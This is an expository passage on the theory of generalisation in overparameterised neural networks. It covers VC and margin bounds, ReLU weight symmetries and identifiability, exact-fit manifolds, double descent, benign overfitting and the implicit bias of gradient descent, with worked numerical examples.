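The first factor grows as a power of N and the second shrinks exponentially, so enough data will always make the product small, but the amount needed can be very large. The network with four layers of 100 and one output unit has 301 threshold units and, with biases, 30,401 weights. For N = W and ε = 0.1, the formula's upper limit on the probability is a number with more than 97,000 digits. The limit only drops below 1 at about 2,400 examples per weight.

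Better constants would reduce that figure, but they wouldn't help when W greatly exceeds N. The argument relies on the network being unable to produce all 2^(2N) labellings of the 2N points. If the VC dimension is 2N or more, the network can produce all of them for some sets of 2N points. On such a set, whatever the N training labels are, each possible labelling of the other N points is produced by some network that fits the training labels exactly. In that case, no useful guarantee can cover all exact fits and all sources of data.

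The VC dimension of a practical network is usually at least about W, the number of weights. For threshold networks it grows in proportion to W log W. For ReLU networks with L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W, so this maximum increases with depth.

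Their proof of the lower limit shows how a weight can account for more than one label. They write a string of labels into the binary digits of a single weight, and later layers read the digits out in blocks. An earlier proof read them one at a time, which gave a weaker limit. Even with blocks of a single digit, their formula gives a network with 1,322 weights and 53 layers that can label a certain set of 10,000 points in every possible way. The weights must be chosen very precisely, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find them.

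Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that VC bounds stop being informative on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, once a network has 72 units in its first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units already have about 56,500 weights.

A bound that allows an error rate of up to 100% is consistent with an actual rate of 1%, so these bounds don't predict that a larger network will do badly. Martin and Mahoney (2017) similarly argue, in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, that VC theory gives a smooth upper limit on the error, while the error itself may change abruptly as the amount of data or noise changes. They prefer methods from statistical physics, which calculate typical behaviour instead of the worst case. The worst case can occur in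 practice, since large networks can fit random labels, but a limit based on everything the weights could do doesn't show what training on real data makes them do.

### The size of the weights

Baum and Haussler also showed that the number of examples needed depends less on W when most weights are zero. It then depends mainly on the number of non-zero weights, even if nobody knows in advance which weights those are, and only logarithmically on the size of the full network. For 100 active units and an error rate of 10%, choosing the non-zero weights from a million possible connections multiplies the number of examples needed per non-zero weight by about 2.3.

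Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, removed the number of weights from the bound. The result applies to networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve between two limits. The absolute values of each unit's incoming weights may add up to at most A, but the network can have any number of units.

The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts how many points a network can label in every way while keeping its output at least a margin γ from the dividing line. If no input exceeds B in size, this dimension for a network with one hidden layer is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

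B²A⁶ · log n / γ⁴

The number of hidden units doesn't appear, so the bound can be finite even when the VC dimension is infinite.

This is because the output unit computes a weighted sum whose total weight is limited. A small selection of the hidden units can approximate such a sum, with a mean squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number selected. The number needed depends on A and the required accuracy, not on the original number of hidden units. A very wide network with small weights is therefore close to some much narrower network, and at a coarse enough scale the two have the same labels.

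Under the bound, a training example counts as correct only if the output has the correct sign and is at least as large in size as the margin. Ordinary training helps outputs meet this condition. Suppose that the targets are +1 and −1 and the mean squared error on the training set is 0.01. As Bartlett shows, at most 0.01/(1 − 0.5)², or 4%, of the examples can then have an output with the wrong sign or a size below 0.5. The bound also gives a reason for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and for stopping training before the weights have grown.

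This is a much better candidate than W for explaining why large networks generalise, but the bound grows very quickly with depth. The required number of examples contains the factor (cA)^(L(L+1)), where c is a constant. With five layers, A = 2 and c = 1, that factor alone is about a billion. Later researchers developed other bounds based on the size of the weights. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, list several, including some that don't depend on the size of the network but require it to have no biases. When Dziugaite and Roy calculated the best bounds of this type available in 2017 for ReLU networks trained in the usual way, the results were as uninformative as the VC bounds. (They obtained a meaningful guarantee by a different method, which starts from a prior probability distribution over the weights.)

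A further difficulty with ReLUs is that the function doesn't determine the size of the weights. In the two-weight network from the first section, y = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), the settings (2, 3) and (0.001, 6000) give the same function, although the second contains a very large weight. A bound based on the size of the weights should therefore use the smallest weights in the function equivalence class, which are not necessarily the ones that training found.

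## Which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged

The settings (2, 3) and (0.001, 6000) give the same function because one weight can shrink while the other grows to make up for it. A slightly larger network shows the two kinds of change that work in every ReLU network. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

y = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, x − 1)

Each hidden unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight. These are (1, 0, 2) for one unit and (1, −1, 3) for the other. The output also has a bias, which is zero here, so the network has seven weights in all.

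A permutation swaps units. If the first unit takes the weights (1, −1, 3) and the second takes (1, 0, 2), the network adds the same two numbers in the other order. Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weight and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weight by the same number. For example, a factor of 3 turns (1, −1, 3) into (3, −3, 1). The unit's output triples, but its outgoing weight is a third as large, so its contribution to the network's output stays the same. Any positive factor c works, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z).

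Permuting the n units in a layer produces n! separate copies of a weight setting. Rescaling produces a continuous family with one dimension per hidden unit, so it accounts for two of the seven dimensions in this example. The other five correspond to the two points where the function's graph bends (x = 0 and x = 1), the change of slope at each (2 and 3), and the output bias.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes that other kinds of network allow. If a unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function, flipping the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged. This adds copies to the equivalence class but no dimensions. Two neighbouring linear layers allow many more changes, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them, as in Baldi's autoencoder. If both layers have 100-by-100 weights,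 these changes account for 10,000 of the 20,000 dimensions. Putting ReLUs between the layers cuts the 10,000 to 100, one for each hidden unit. Baldi's linear examples therefore have far larger classes than ReLU networks of the same size.

Attention, the component of a language model that combines information from different tokens, multiplies two weight matrices together. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them, and absorbing one into each weight matrix, changes the weights but not the product, so the outputs stay the same. If each weight matrix is 768 by 64, these changes account for 64² = 4,096 of the pair's 98,304 dimensions, or about 4%.

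### Recovering the weights from the function

Permutation and rescaling are easy to find, but it is harder to show that no other changes to the weights leave a network's function the same. In 1992, Sussmann gave conditions under which the smallest network of S-shaped units that computes a given function is unique apart from the obvious changes. In 1994, Fefferman gave conditions under which the function of a tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights.

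ReLU networks took longer to analyse, because a ReLU that outputs zero can hide what earlier layers do. Phuong and Lampert (2020) covered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, and Grigsby and colleagues (2023) covered those whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer.

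They call a weight setting identifiable if permutation and rescaling are the only ways to get another setting that computes the same function. Every architecture they cover has at least one open region where all settings are identifiable, so a small enough change to a setting in that region leaves it identifiable.

The proof recovers the weights from the places where the function's slope changes. With two inputs, a unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A unit in the second layer also switches along a line, but this line bends wherever it crosses one from the first layer. The bends therefore show which lines belong to later layers. Rolnick and Kording had already used this geometry in 2020 to reconstruct networks. Grillo and Montúfar show, for any architecture they cover, how to choose weights so that all the necessary crossings exist and no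 later layer hides them.

This settles the functional dimension of these architectures, the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can alter the function. For a chosen set of inputs, a small change to one of the W weights produces a list of changes in the outputs. The functional dimension is the largest number of these W lists that can be linearly independent, over all choices of inputs and weights. With H hidden units, it can't exceed W − H, because each unit gives one direction, rescaling, that leaves the function unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar prove that it equals W − H.

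The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't establish that most weight settings are identifiable, and at some settings the number of independent directions can be lower than W − H.

### Counting functions to a given accuracy

Baldi's criterion applies only when the number of equivalence classes is finite, but a ReLU network with real-valued weights has infinitely many. A covering number gives a finite count by ignoring small differences. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function the network can compute is within ε of one of them at every input.

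Suppose y = wx, with w and x both between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.05, the ten functions with w = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 are enough to come within ε of every function in the set. For ε = 0.005, we need a hundred. If y = w₁x + w₂, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of functions needed by a hundred instead of ten, because both weights have to be specified. But if y = w₂w₁x, with both weights between 0 and 1, the original ten functions are enough again, because the output depends only on the product w₂w₁, which is also between 0 and 1. The covering number grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent is the dimension of the set of functions, however many weights describe them.

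For ReLU networks with a limit on the size of each weight, Deng and colleagues prove that the exponent is W − H. Their upper bound on the covering number is

(C/G) · (1/ε)^(W − H)

where G is the number of permutations and C depends on the architecture. Earlier upper bounds of this type had the exponent W, and one of them already included the division by G. Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the exponent W − H for networks whose hidden layers have at least two units, so no further symmetry can reduce it. (They show that the division by G is unavoidable too, at least for networks with one hidden layer and for architectures where almost all weight settings are identifiable.)

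Any sufficiently smooth rule that transforms every weight setting of a network without ever changing its function must be a combination of permutation and rescaling. This is another reason not to expect further reductions from grouping equivalent weight settings, although other changes could still leave the function unchanged at particular weights.

### The saving in a network of ordinary size

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, a reasonable size for the MNIST digits, has 1,796,010 weights. Rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden unit, or 2,000 in total, which is 0.11% of the dimensions.

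Each hidden layer has 1000! permutations, so G = (1000!)². Dividing by G removes about 17,000 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. If ε is about 0.001, each dimension contributes about 10 bits to the logarithm of the bound, so rescaling removes 20,000 bits. Together, the two reductions are about 0.2% of the 18 million bits that W dimensions would contribute.

Rescaling accounts for a smaller share of a network's dimensions as the network gets wider, so small examples are misleading. It accounts for half the dimensions of y = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and two sevenths of those in the network at the start of this section, but only about one in n in a layer where n units each receive n inputs. The proportional reduction is therefore smallest in wide networks, which usually have the most weights in excess of training examples.

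Function equivalence classes are therefore too small to explain why a network of this kind need not overfit. The 60,000 MNIST training images have ten target numbers each, which gives 600,000 equations. Treating all equivalent weight settings as one still leaves 1,794,010 dimensions, about three for every equation. Under a rule of ten examples per weight, this would reduce the number of images needed from 17.96 million to 17.94 million.

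Deng and colleagues reach a similar result for prediction error. In regression with Gaussian noise, their guarantee for least squares depends on W − H instead of W, and they prove that this dependence can't be improved for a fixed architecture as the sample grows. This limit applies to guarantees, so it doesn't rule out good predictions from fewer examples when the data are favourable.

### Weight settings with larger classes

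Some weight settings belong to much larger classes because they are reducible, meaning that a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. Suppose the seven-weight network computes y = 2·max(0, x), which needs only one hidden unit. The spare unit can have an outgoing weight of zero, and its incoming weight and bias can then take any values. Alternatively, both units can bend at x = 0, with slopes that add up to 2. Either way, the class has three dimensions instead of two.

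The difference is large in a wide network. Suppose that the 784-1000-1000-10 network computes a function that needs only 500 units in each hidden layer. We can set the weights from the spare units to the units in use and the outputs to zero. The spare units' incoming weights and biases can then take any values, which gives 500 × 785 + 500 × 1,001 = 893,000 dimensions. Rescaling the units in use adds 1,000. The class therefore has at least 894,000 dimensions, nearly half the network's total number of weights and biases, whereas the class of an identifiable setting has 2,000.

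This is a more promising source of an explanation, because it gives simple functions larger classes than complicated ones. The explanation also requires training or chance to favour the larger classes, which their dimension alone doesn't establish. Random starting weights are practically never exactly zero. A unit in the second hidden layer can also be spare if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative, because the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative and so the unit never switches on. With 1,000 incoming weights and random signs, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰¹. Weights near a reducible setting can nonetheless compute nearly the same function, and singular learning theory bases a measure of complexity on how much room there is around such settings.

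Reducible settings are not the only exceptions. The function

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. It has two bends, so it needs both hidden units. But we can turn both units round and write it as max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x) + 1, which no permutation or rescaling of the original produces. Turning each unit round adds a linear function to the output, and here the two additions cancel except for a constant, which the output bias absorbs.

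Deeper networks can have continuous freedom of this hidden kind. Take two inputs and let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂) be the outputs of the first hidden layer. The second layer and the output are

u₁ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ + 1), u₂ = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ + 1), y = u₁ − u₂

Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, both second-layer units are always on, and y is h₁ − h₂. Changing the weights in u₁ from 2 and 1 to 5 and 1, and those in u₂ from 1 and 2 to 4 and 2, gives the same result. Yet the network needs every hidden unit. With only one second-layer unit, the output could be unbounded in only one direction, while h₁ − h₂ is unbounded in both. This network has 15 weights and 4 hidden units, so its functional dimension is 11, but at these weights small changes can alter the function in only 7 independent ways.

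Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, identify such always-on units as one source of extra freedom. Another arises only from the interaction between layers. If every second-layer unit is off along the whole line where a first-layer unit switches, that line cannot be detected from the output, and the first-layer weights can vary without changing the function. The paper constructs networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. For three-layer bottleneck networks, it describes the entire equivalence class of almost every weight setting and gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether two settings compute the same function.

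These exceptions can fill whole regions of weight settings. Grillo and Montúfar show that the same architecture can have one open region where the settings are identifiable and another where some continuous freedom remains even though no unit is spare. Nobody has shown that training usually ends in regions where this freedom is large enough to close a gap of a million dimensions.

### Exact fits to a training set

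Far more weight changes are allowed if the outputs must stay the same only on the training inputs. Suppose the network at the start of this section has the training inputs −1, 0.5 and 2, with targets 0, 1 and 7, and fits all three. Its second unit, with weights (1, −1, 3), is on at only one of these inputs, x = 2, where it contributes 3. The weights (1, −1.5, 6) contribute the same amount there and are still off at the other two inputs, so the new setting belongs to the same training-set equivalence class. At x = 4, however, the original network gives 17 and the new one gives 23.

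The three examples give three equations for seven weights, which leaves a four-dimensional set of exact fits. Rescaling accounts for two of the four dimensions, and moving in the other two changes the function. Cooper proved in 2018 that, more generally, the exact fits usually form a surface of dimension W − N when a network has one output and more weights (W) than training examples (N). With k outputs per example, the dimension is W − kN.

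For the 784-1000-1000-10 network and the full MNIST training set, the set of exact fits has 1,796,010 − 600,000 = 1,196,010 dimensions. Rescaling supplies only 2,000 of them, or 0.17%, so unless the weights are among the exceptions described above, moving in almost any direction within the set changes the function. Zhao and colleagues write that symmetry explains much of the freedom in sets of this kind, but that seems not to hold for this network if symmetry means changes that preserve the function on all inputs.

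The formula W − kN doesn't depend on the targets. With random digit labels, the set of exact fits would have the same dimension, but those fits would be useless for recognising digits. The dimension therefore can't explain why exact fits to the correct labels predict well.

### More freedom than the count predicts

Cooper's count assumes that the equations are independent. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) shows that the equations can be far from independent in trained networks. The main network in the paper has three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and ten outputs, and takes MNIST images compressed to 256 numbers each. Lanzillotta and Hofmann trained it three times on all 60,000 training images, each time from a different random start, then looked for weight changes that leave its outputs the same on 10,000 of those images.

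The network has 67,210 weights, and 10,000 images with ten outputs each give 100,000 equations. Although there are more equations than weights, between 16% and 64% of the dimensions in the second and third hidden layers were free when the network had fitted nearly all the training images. Each of these layers has 16,512 weights, so only about 6,000 to 14,000 of the 100,000 equations were independent, depending on the layer and the run.

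These percentages refer to changes in one layer at a time. Lanzillotta and Hofmann first fix which units are on for each image. The outputs then depend linearly on the weights of any single layer, so linear algebra can find the directions in which those weights can move without changing the outputs for those images. The outputs stay exactly the same as long as no unit switches on or off.

Much of the freedom comes from units that are on for only a few images, like the second unit in the three-example network. A unit in one of these layers has 129 incoming weights, including its bias. Each image that turns the unit on imposes at most one condition on those weights, and the other images impose none. A unit that is on for only 50 of the 10,000 images therefore has at least 79 free directions. Some units were off for all 10,000 images, so their incoming weights were entirely free, at least for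 small changes.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how far the weights can move along free directions before the outputs change. They used a smaller network, with 64 units in each hidden layer and 25,418 weights, and combined the free directions from all its layers. They then moved the trained weights in a straight line along random mixtures of these directions until the outputs changed by more than 0.001 on average. The typical distance was about 300 times as large as for directions chosen at random from all the weights. After 500 passes through the training data, the outputs stayed within this tolerance for at least ten times the distance at which the first unit switched on or off.

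When this smaller network had fitted nearly all the images, it had between 3,221 and 3,824 directions in which small changes to the weights left the outputs unchanged, and rescaling accounted for only 192 of them.

The results depend on the type of network. With GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, Lanzillotta and Hofmann could not establish that changing the weights in any direction leaves the outputs exactly unchanged, but they found many directions that nearly do. In ReLU networks, batch normalisation, which standardises the inputs to each unit, substantially reduced the freedom to change the weights without affecting the outputs.

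### Freedom, width and test error

Wider networks had a larger share of free dimensions after 500 passes through the training data. In the second hidden layer, the share rose from 6.7% with 32 units per layer to 87.9% with 256. The number of weights in that layer grew 62-fold, from 1,056 to 65,792, but the number of directions that affected the outputs grew only about eightfold, from roughly 1,000 to 8,000. This fits the idea that many of the added weights go unused. But Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no steady increase with width among networks with the same training accuracy, so much of the effect depends on how long training continues. Adding layers reduced the free share, which fell in the second hidden layer from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five.

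The freedom also predicts test error poorly. In the main network, the free share of the second layer rose from 16–26% when training accuracy first reached 99.9% to 58–66% after 500 passes. Over the same period, the free share of the third layer rose from 42–50% to around 90%, while accuracy on test images stayed at about 97.5%.

### What happens on new images

Most of the free directions in the main network were also free on images it was not trained on. Lanzillotta and Hofmann added 10,000 test images to the original 10,000 and counted the directions that remained free. After 500 passes, the new images removed about 4% to 6% of the free directions in the second layer and 2% to 3% in the third. Earlier in training, when accuracy had just reached 99.9%, they removed 16% to 30% in the second layer and 6% to 11% in the third.

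For this network, many weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged on the training images also leave them unchanged on similar images. But the test doesn't show whether those outputs are correct. Adding images of random noise removed even fewer directions, about 0.1% in the second layer and 1% in the third, although such images have no correct digit.

The main network is also an unusual example of over-parameterisation, because it has slightly more weights than training images but the images supply almost nine equations per weight. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also trained the same architecture on only 1,000 images, which supply 10,000 equations. In those networks, each middle layer had exactly the freedom that counting predicts, 16,512 − 10,000 = 6,512 dimensions. The networks trained on all 60,000 images had more freedom in these layers when measured on the same 1,000 images, so training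 on more data had increased that freedom.

With so few images, the free directions of different layers could no longer all be combined. The middle layers and the output layer had 13,034 free dimensions when changed separately, but Lanzillotta and Hofmann could combine only 6,719 or 7,999 of them, depending on which layer they started from. When they moved the weights in directions that were free on 1,000 images, the outputs for those images stayed almost exactly the same at first, but the outputs for other images began to change immediately.

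## What gradient descent selects when many solutions fit

For the 784-1000-1000-10 network in the previous section, the exact fits to the MNIST training images form a set with more than a million dimensions, but training ends at only one of them. For a few simple models, mathematicians have worked out exactly which solution training reaches, and these results explain good predictions that equivalence classes can't.

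### The exact fit with the smallest weights

A linear regression with two weights and one training example, whose inputs are both 1 and whose target is 2, fits exactly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, as at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, 5). The squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², changes equally fast with either weight, so gradient descent always moves both by the same amount. If it starts from (0, 0), the only exact fit it can reach is (1, 1).

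This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Its sum is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (−3, 5). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that gradient descent from zero finds this solution in linear regression if the steps are small enough. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of training inputs. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector at right angles to every training input, since otherwise the model's output on some training example would change. That vector is therefore also at right angles to the final weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem adding it increases the sum of squares.

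The solution gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. From (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), because the difference between the weights stays at 3. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) call the directions in which training leaves the weights unchanged a frozen subspace. It has at least W − N dimensions, and any random starting values in those directions remain after training and add to the error. With ten weights per example and no noise, training from zero gives 0.9 times the error of always predicting zero. Starting from random weights as large as the true ones doubles that to 1.8.

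The solution also depends on the units of measurement. If the second input is 10 instead of 1, gradient descent from zero ends at about (0.02, 0.2), and the second input now accounts for 1.98 of the output of 2. The minimum-norm solution relies mostly on the inputs that vary most, and whether it predicts well depends largely on whether those inputs are the relevant ones.

### The peak at W = N

Hastie and colleagues calculated how well the minimum-norm solution predicts in large regressions whose inputs, or features, are independent and have variance 1. Write g for W/N, r² for the sum of the squared true weights and s² for the variance of the noise in the targets. The risk is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free target for a new input. It approaches

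s² · g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1

Below g = 1, the formula describes ordinary least squares, which has only one solution. The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, so always predicting zero has a risk of 1. The last column, calculated from a formula in Advani and colleagues, gives the risk with the best amount of weight decay.

| g = W/N | Minimum norm | Best weight decay |
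|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The risk of the minimum-norm solution grows without limit as W approaches N from either side, and falls again as W increases beyond N. This pattern is called double descent, and experimenters also find it in trained neural networks.

A small example shows why more weights can help. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct targets are 1 and 1.1, but errors of +0.1 and −0.1 change them to 1.1 and 1. The only exact fit is then (1.1, −1). Because the inputs are so similar, fitting these small errors pushes the second weight far from its true value. Adding a third feature, unrelated to the target, that is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second changes the minimum-norm solution to roughly (1.05, 0.05, 0.05). For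 new inputs with independent features of variance 1, the risk drops from 4.01 to 0.91, compared with 2 for always predicting zero.

Advani and colleagues traced how this happens during training. They split the weights into components along perpendicular directions, chosen so that gradient descent changes each component independently. Each direction has a value λ, which measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. The error from not yet having learned the true weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time in suitable units, while the error from fitting noise grows towards s²/λ. Directions with a small λ are therefore the slowest to learn and collect the most noise in the end.

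When W exceeds N and the inputs are scaled to have length 1 on average, the smallest non-zero λ in a large problem is about (1 − √(N/W))². At g = 1.1 this is 0.002, so training multiplies the noise in that direction by more than 400. At g = 10 it is 0.47, and the factor is about 2. The frozen directions, where λ = 0, collect no noise.

The same analysis explains why stopping training early helps, before the weights fit the noise along the slow directions. In an example with zero starting weights, stopping at the best moment gave an error within 3% of that from the best weight decay. Under the paper's assumptions about the data, no algorithm can achieve a lower error than the best weight decay.

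The table also shows that a small norm is not enough for good predictions. At ten weights per example, the minimum-norm solution barely beats predicting zero, and even the best weight decay hardly helps. The training inputs span only N of the W directions, so training from zero weights can recover only about a tenth of the signal. The lowest risk above g = 1 is 0.75, at g = 2, three times the risk at g = 0.5, so this model alone would support the old rule.

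### Extra features that help

In the table, all features matter equally and are unrelated to one another. Hastie and colleagues also studied a case in which the target depends on a few hidden quantities and each feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. With 20 hidden quantities, 200 training examples, noise-free targets, and features that are half signal and half noise, their formulas give an average squared error of about 0.92 at g = 1.1, 0.10 at g = 2 and 0.02 at g = 10. Predicting zero gives an error of 1. The error keeps falling as features are added because the noise in separate features averages out. The features vary most along the 20 directions that determine the target, and the minimum-norm solution relies on those directions.

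The targets may also be noisy, and an exact fit then has to reproduce the noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this does almost no harm. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 features with variance 1 that determine the target, and 100,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001.

If one training target is 0.5 too high, the minimum-norm solution fits the error mostly by adding a small multiple of that example's minor features to the weights. The squares of those features sum to about 10, so a multiple of 0.05 raises the output for that example by 0.5. A new input's minor features match the training example's only by chance, so the same change typically moves the output for the new input by about 0.0016. If all 1,000 targets have errors of this size, the combined effect on a new prediction is about 0.05, a tenth of the size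 of the errors the model fitted.

The general condition uses the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Two quantities measure how many small, roughly equal variances remain after the first k:

r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + …)² / (λ²_(k+1) + λ²_(k+2) + …)

Let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times N. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the risk from fitting noise is then, up to constant factors,

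s² · (k/N + N/R_k)

provided that k is well below N. For the true weights to come through as well, r₀ must be small compared with N. In the example, k is 10, r₀ is 20 and R₁₀ is 100,000, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. In the table's model, all the variances are equal and r₀ is W, which can't be small compared with N when W is larger than N.

R_k can't exceed the number of directions left after the first k, so an exact fit to noisy targets is harmless only if W is much larger than N. This reverses the old rule that a model should have fewer weights than training examples. But a large W isn't enough, because the variances must also fall in a suitable way. If there are infinitely many features with fixed variances that fall as a power of k (with a logarithmic correction), they must fall almost exactly like 1/k. If the number of features is finite but grows faster than N, many more patterns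 of variances make an exact fit harmless.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam and Muon, two common alternatives to plain gradient descent, tend towards exact fits whose weights are small by measures other than the sum of squares. In some settings, Adam finds the fit with the smallest possible largest weight. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, give conditions under which such fits are also harmless. For the sum of squares, the total variance of the minor features (10 in the example) must be far below N (1,000), and their number (100,000) must be far above it. The example meets both conditions. For the largest weight, the quantity that must be far below N is 1,000,000 instead of 10, so the guarantee no longer covers the example. For the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, they construct ordinary-looking data on which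 the risk from fitting noise grows with N.

### Good prediction without equivalent weights

The regression with 100,010 weights poses a problem for Baldi's explanation. It has a single layer, and because its features are independent, each function equivalence class contains exactly one weight setting. The 1,000 examples leave a 99,010-dimensional set of exact fits, all of them different functions, and many predict very badly. Gradient descent from zero still reaches one that predicts well. A model with far more weights than examples can therefore predict well without depth or redundant weights. Baldi concedes that regularised linear regression can break the old rule, but this concession is too narrow, because the regression here has no added penalty.

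It is less clear how much of this carries over to neural networks. Hastie and colleagues describe one direct connection. With suitable scaling, the weights of a very wide network hardly move during training, so its output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. Gradient descent then finds the exact fit with the smallest change from the starting weights. But the random starting weights fix the features in this case, whereas practical networks learn their features. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply even to this case, because its features don't meet the theorem's independence assumption. They left extending it to deep networks as an open problem, and Barzilai and Shamir's results are also for linear regression.

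Advani and colleagues generated 300 noisy examples from a ReLU network with 30 hidden units and trained networks of many sizes on them. In their first simulations, they adjusted only the output weights. The largest network, with 16,326 hidden units, predicted best when they stopped training at the best moment, but when they trained much longer, the best network had only about 60. With much less noise, the largest was best even without early stopping. Training both layers on the noisy examples gave a similar pattern, except that the best network after long training had about five hidden units.

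### The widest margin

Classification works differently, because the output only needs the right sign. Multiplying the output for each example by its label, +1 or −1, gives a number z that is positive when the classification is correct. Classifiers usually train on an error function such as e^(−z), which keeps falling as z grows. Once every training example is correct, scaling up all the weights always reduces the error, so the weights grow forever and never reach a minimum, but only their direction affects the classifications.

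Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for a linear classifier that can separate its training examples, this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible. Suppose that two examples have z = 10 and z = 12. If their inputs are equally long, the first changes the weights e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as the second. When the weights have doubled, the values are 20 and 24 and the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction.

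*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that this limit, unlike the one in regression, doesn't depend on the starting point. Take a single example with inputs (1, 1) and label +1, and start from (3, 0) again. The weights become (3 + c, c), and since c grows without limit, their direction approaches (1, 1). It takes about 3 × 10²⁴ steps of size 1 for the smaller weight to reach 90% of the larger, at c = 27. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only as 1/log t, while the training error function falls as 1/t. This slow convergence may be why it can help to continue training long after every training example is classified correctly.

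*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to a guarantee on test error when a network has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, and some bounds on test error, such as the one Bartlett proved in 1998, depend on the margin and not on the number of weights.

Gradient descent finds the widest margin available, but the guarantee is useful only if that margin is reasonably wide, which depends on the data. If the training inputs are N vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the largest margin is 1/√N for every possible labelling, including random ones. That is too narrow for such a bound to be useful.

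This result extends further into deep networks than the others in this section. In 2020, Lyu and Li proved a version for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks without biases are an example. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li also saw the margin grow during training on MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including many with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation under those two optimisers.

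The versions for deep networks are weaker than the linear one. They apply only after training has brought the error function below a threshold, and Cai and colleagues need a lower threshold for networks that are further from homogeneous. These versions also prove only that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which a direction can meet without having the largest margin.

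### Depth and low rank

Suppose we know three entries of a two-by-two matrix, with first row (1, 2) and second row (3, ?), and want to predict the fourth. Any number fits the data. If each entry is a separate weight, as in a single linear layer, gradient descent starting from zero never changes the missing entry, so it predicts 0. If the matrix is instead the product of two layers' weight matrices and training starts from tiny random weights, gradient descent predicts a number near 6, which makes the second row about three times the first. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one, where rank is the number of independent rows.

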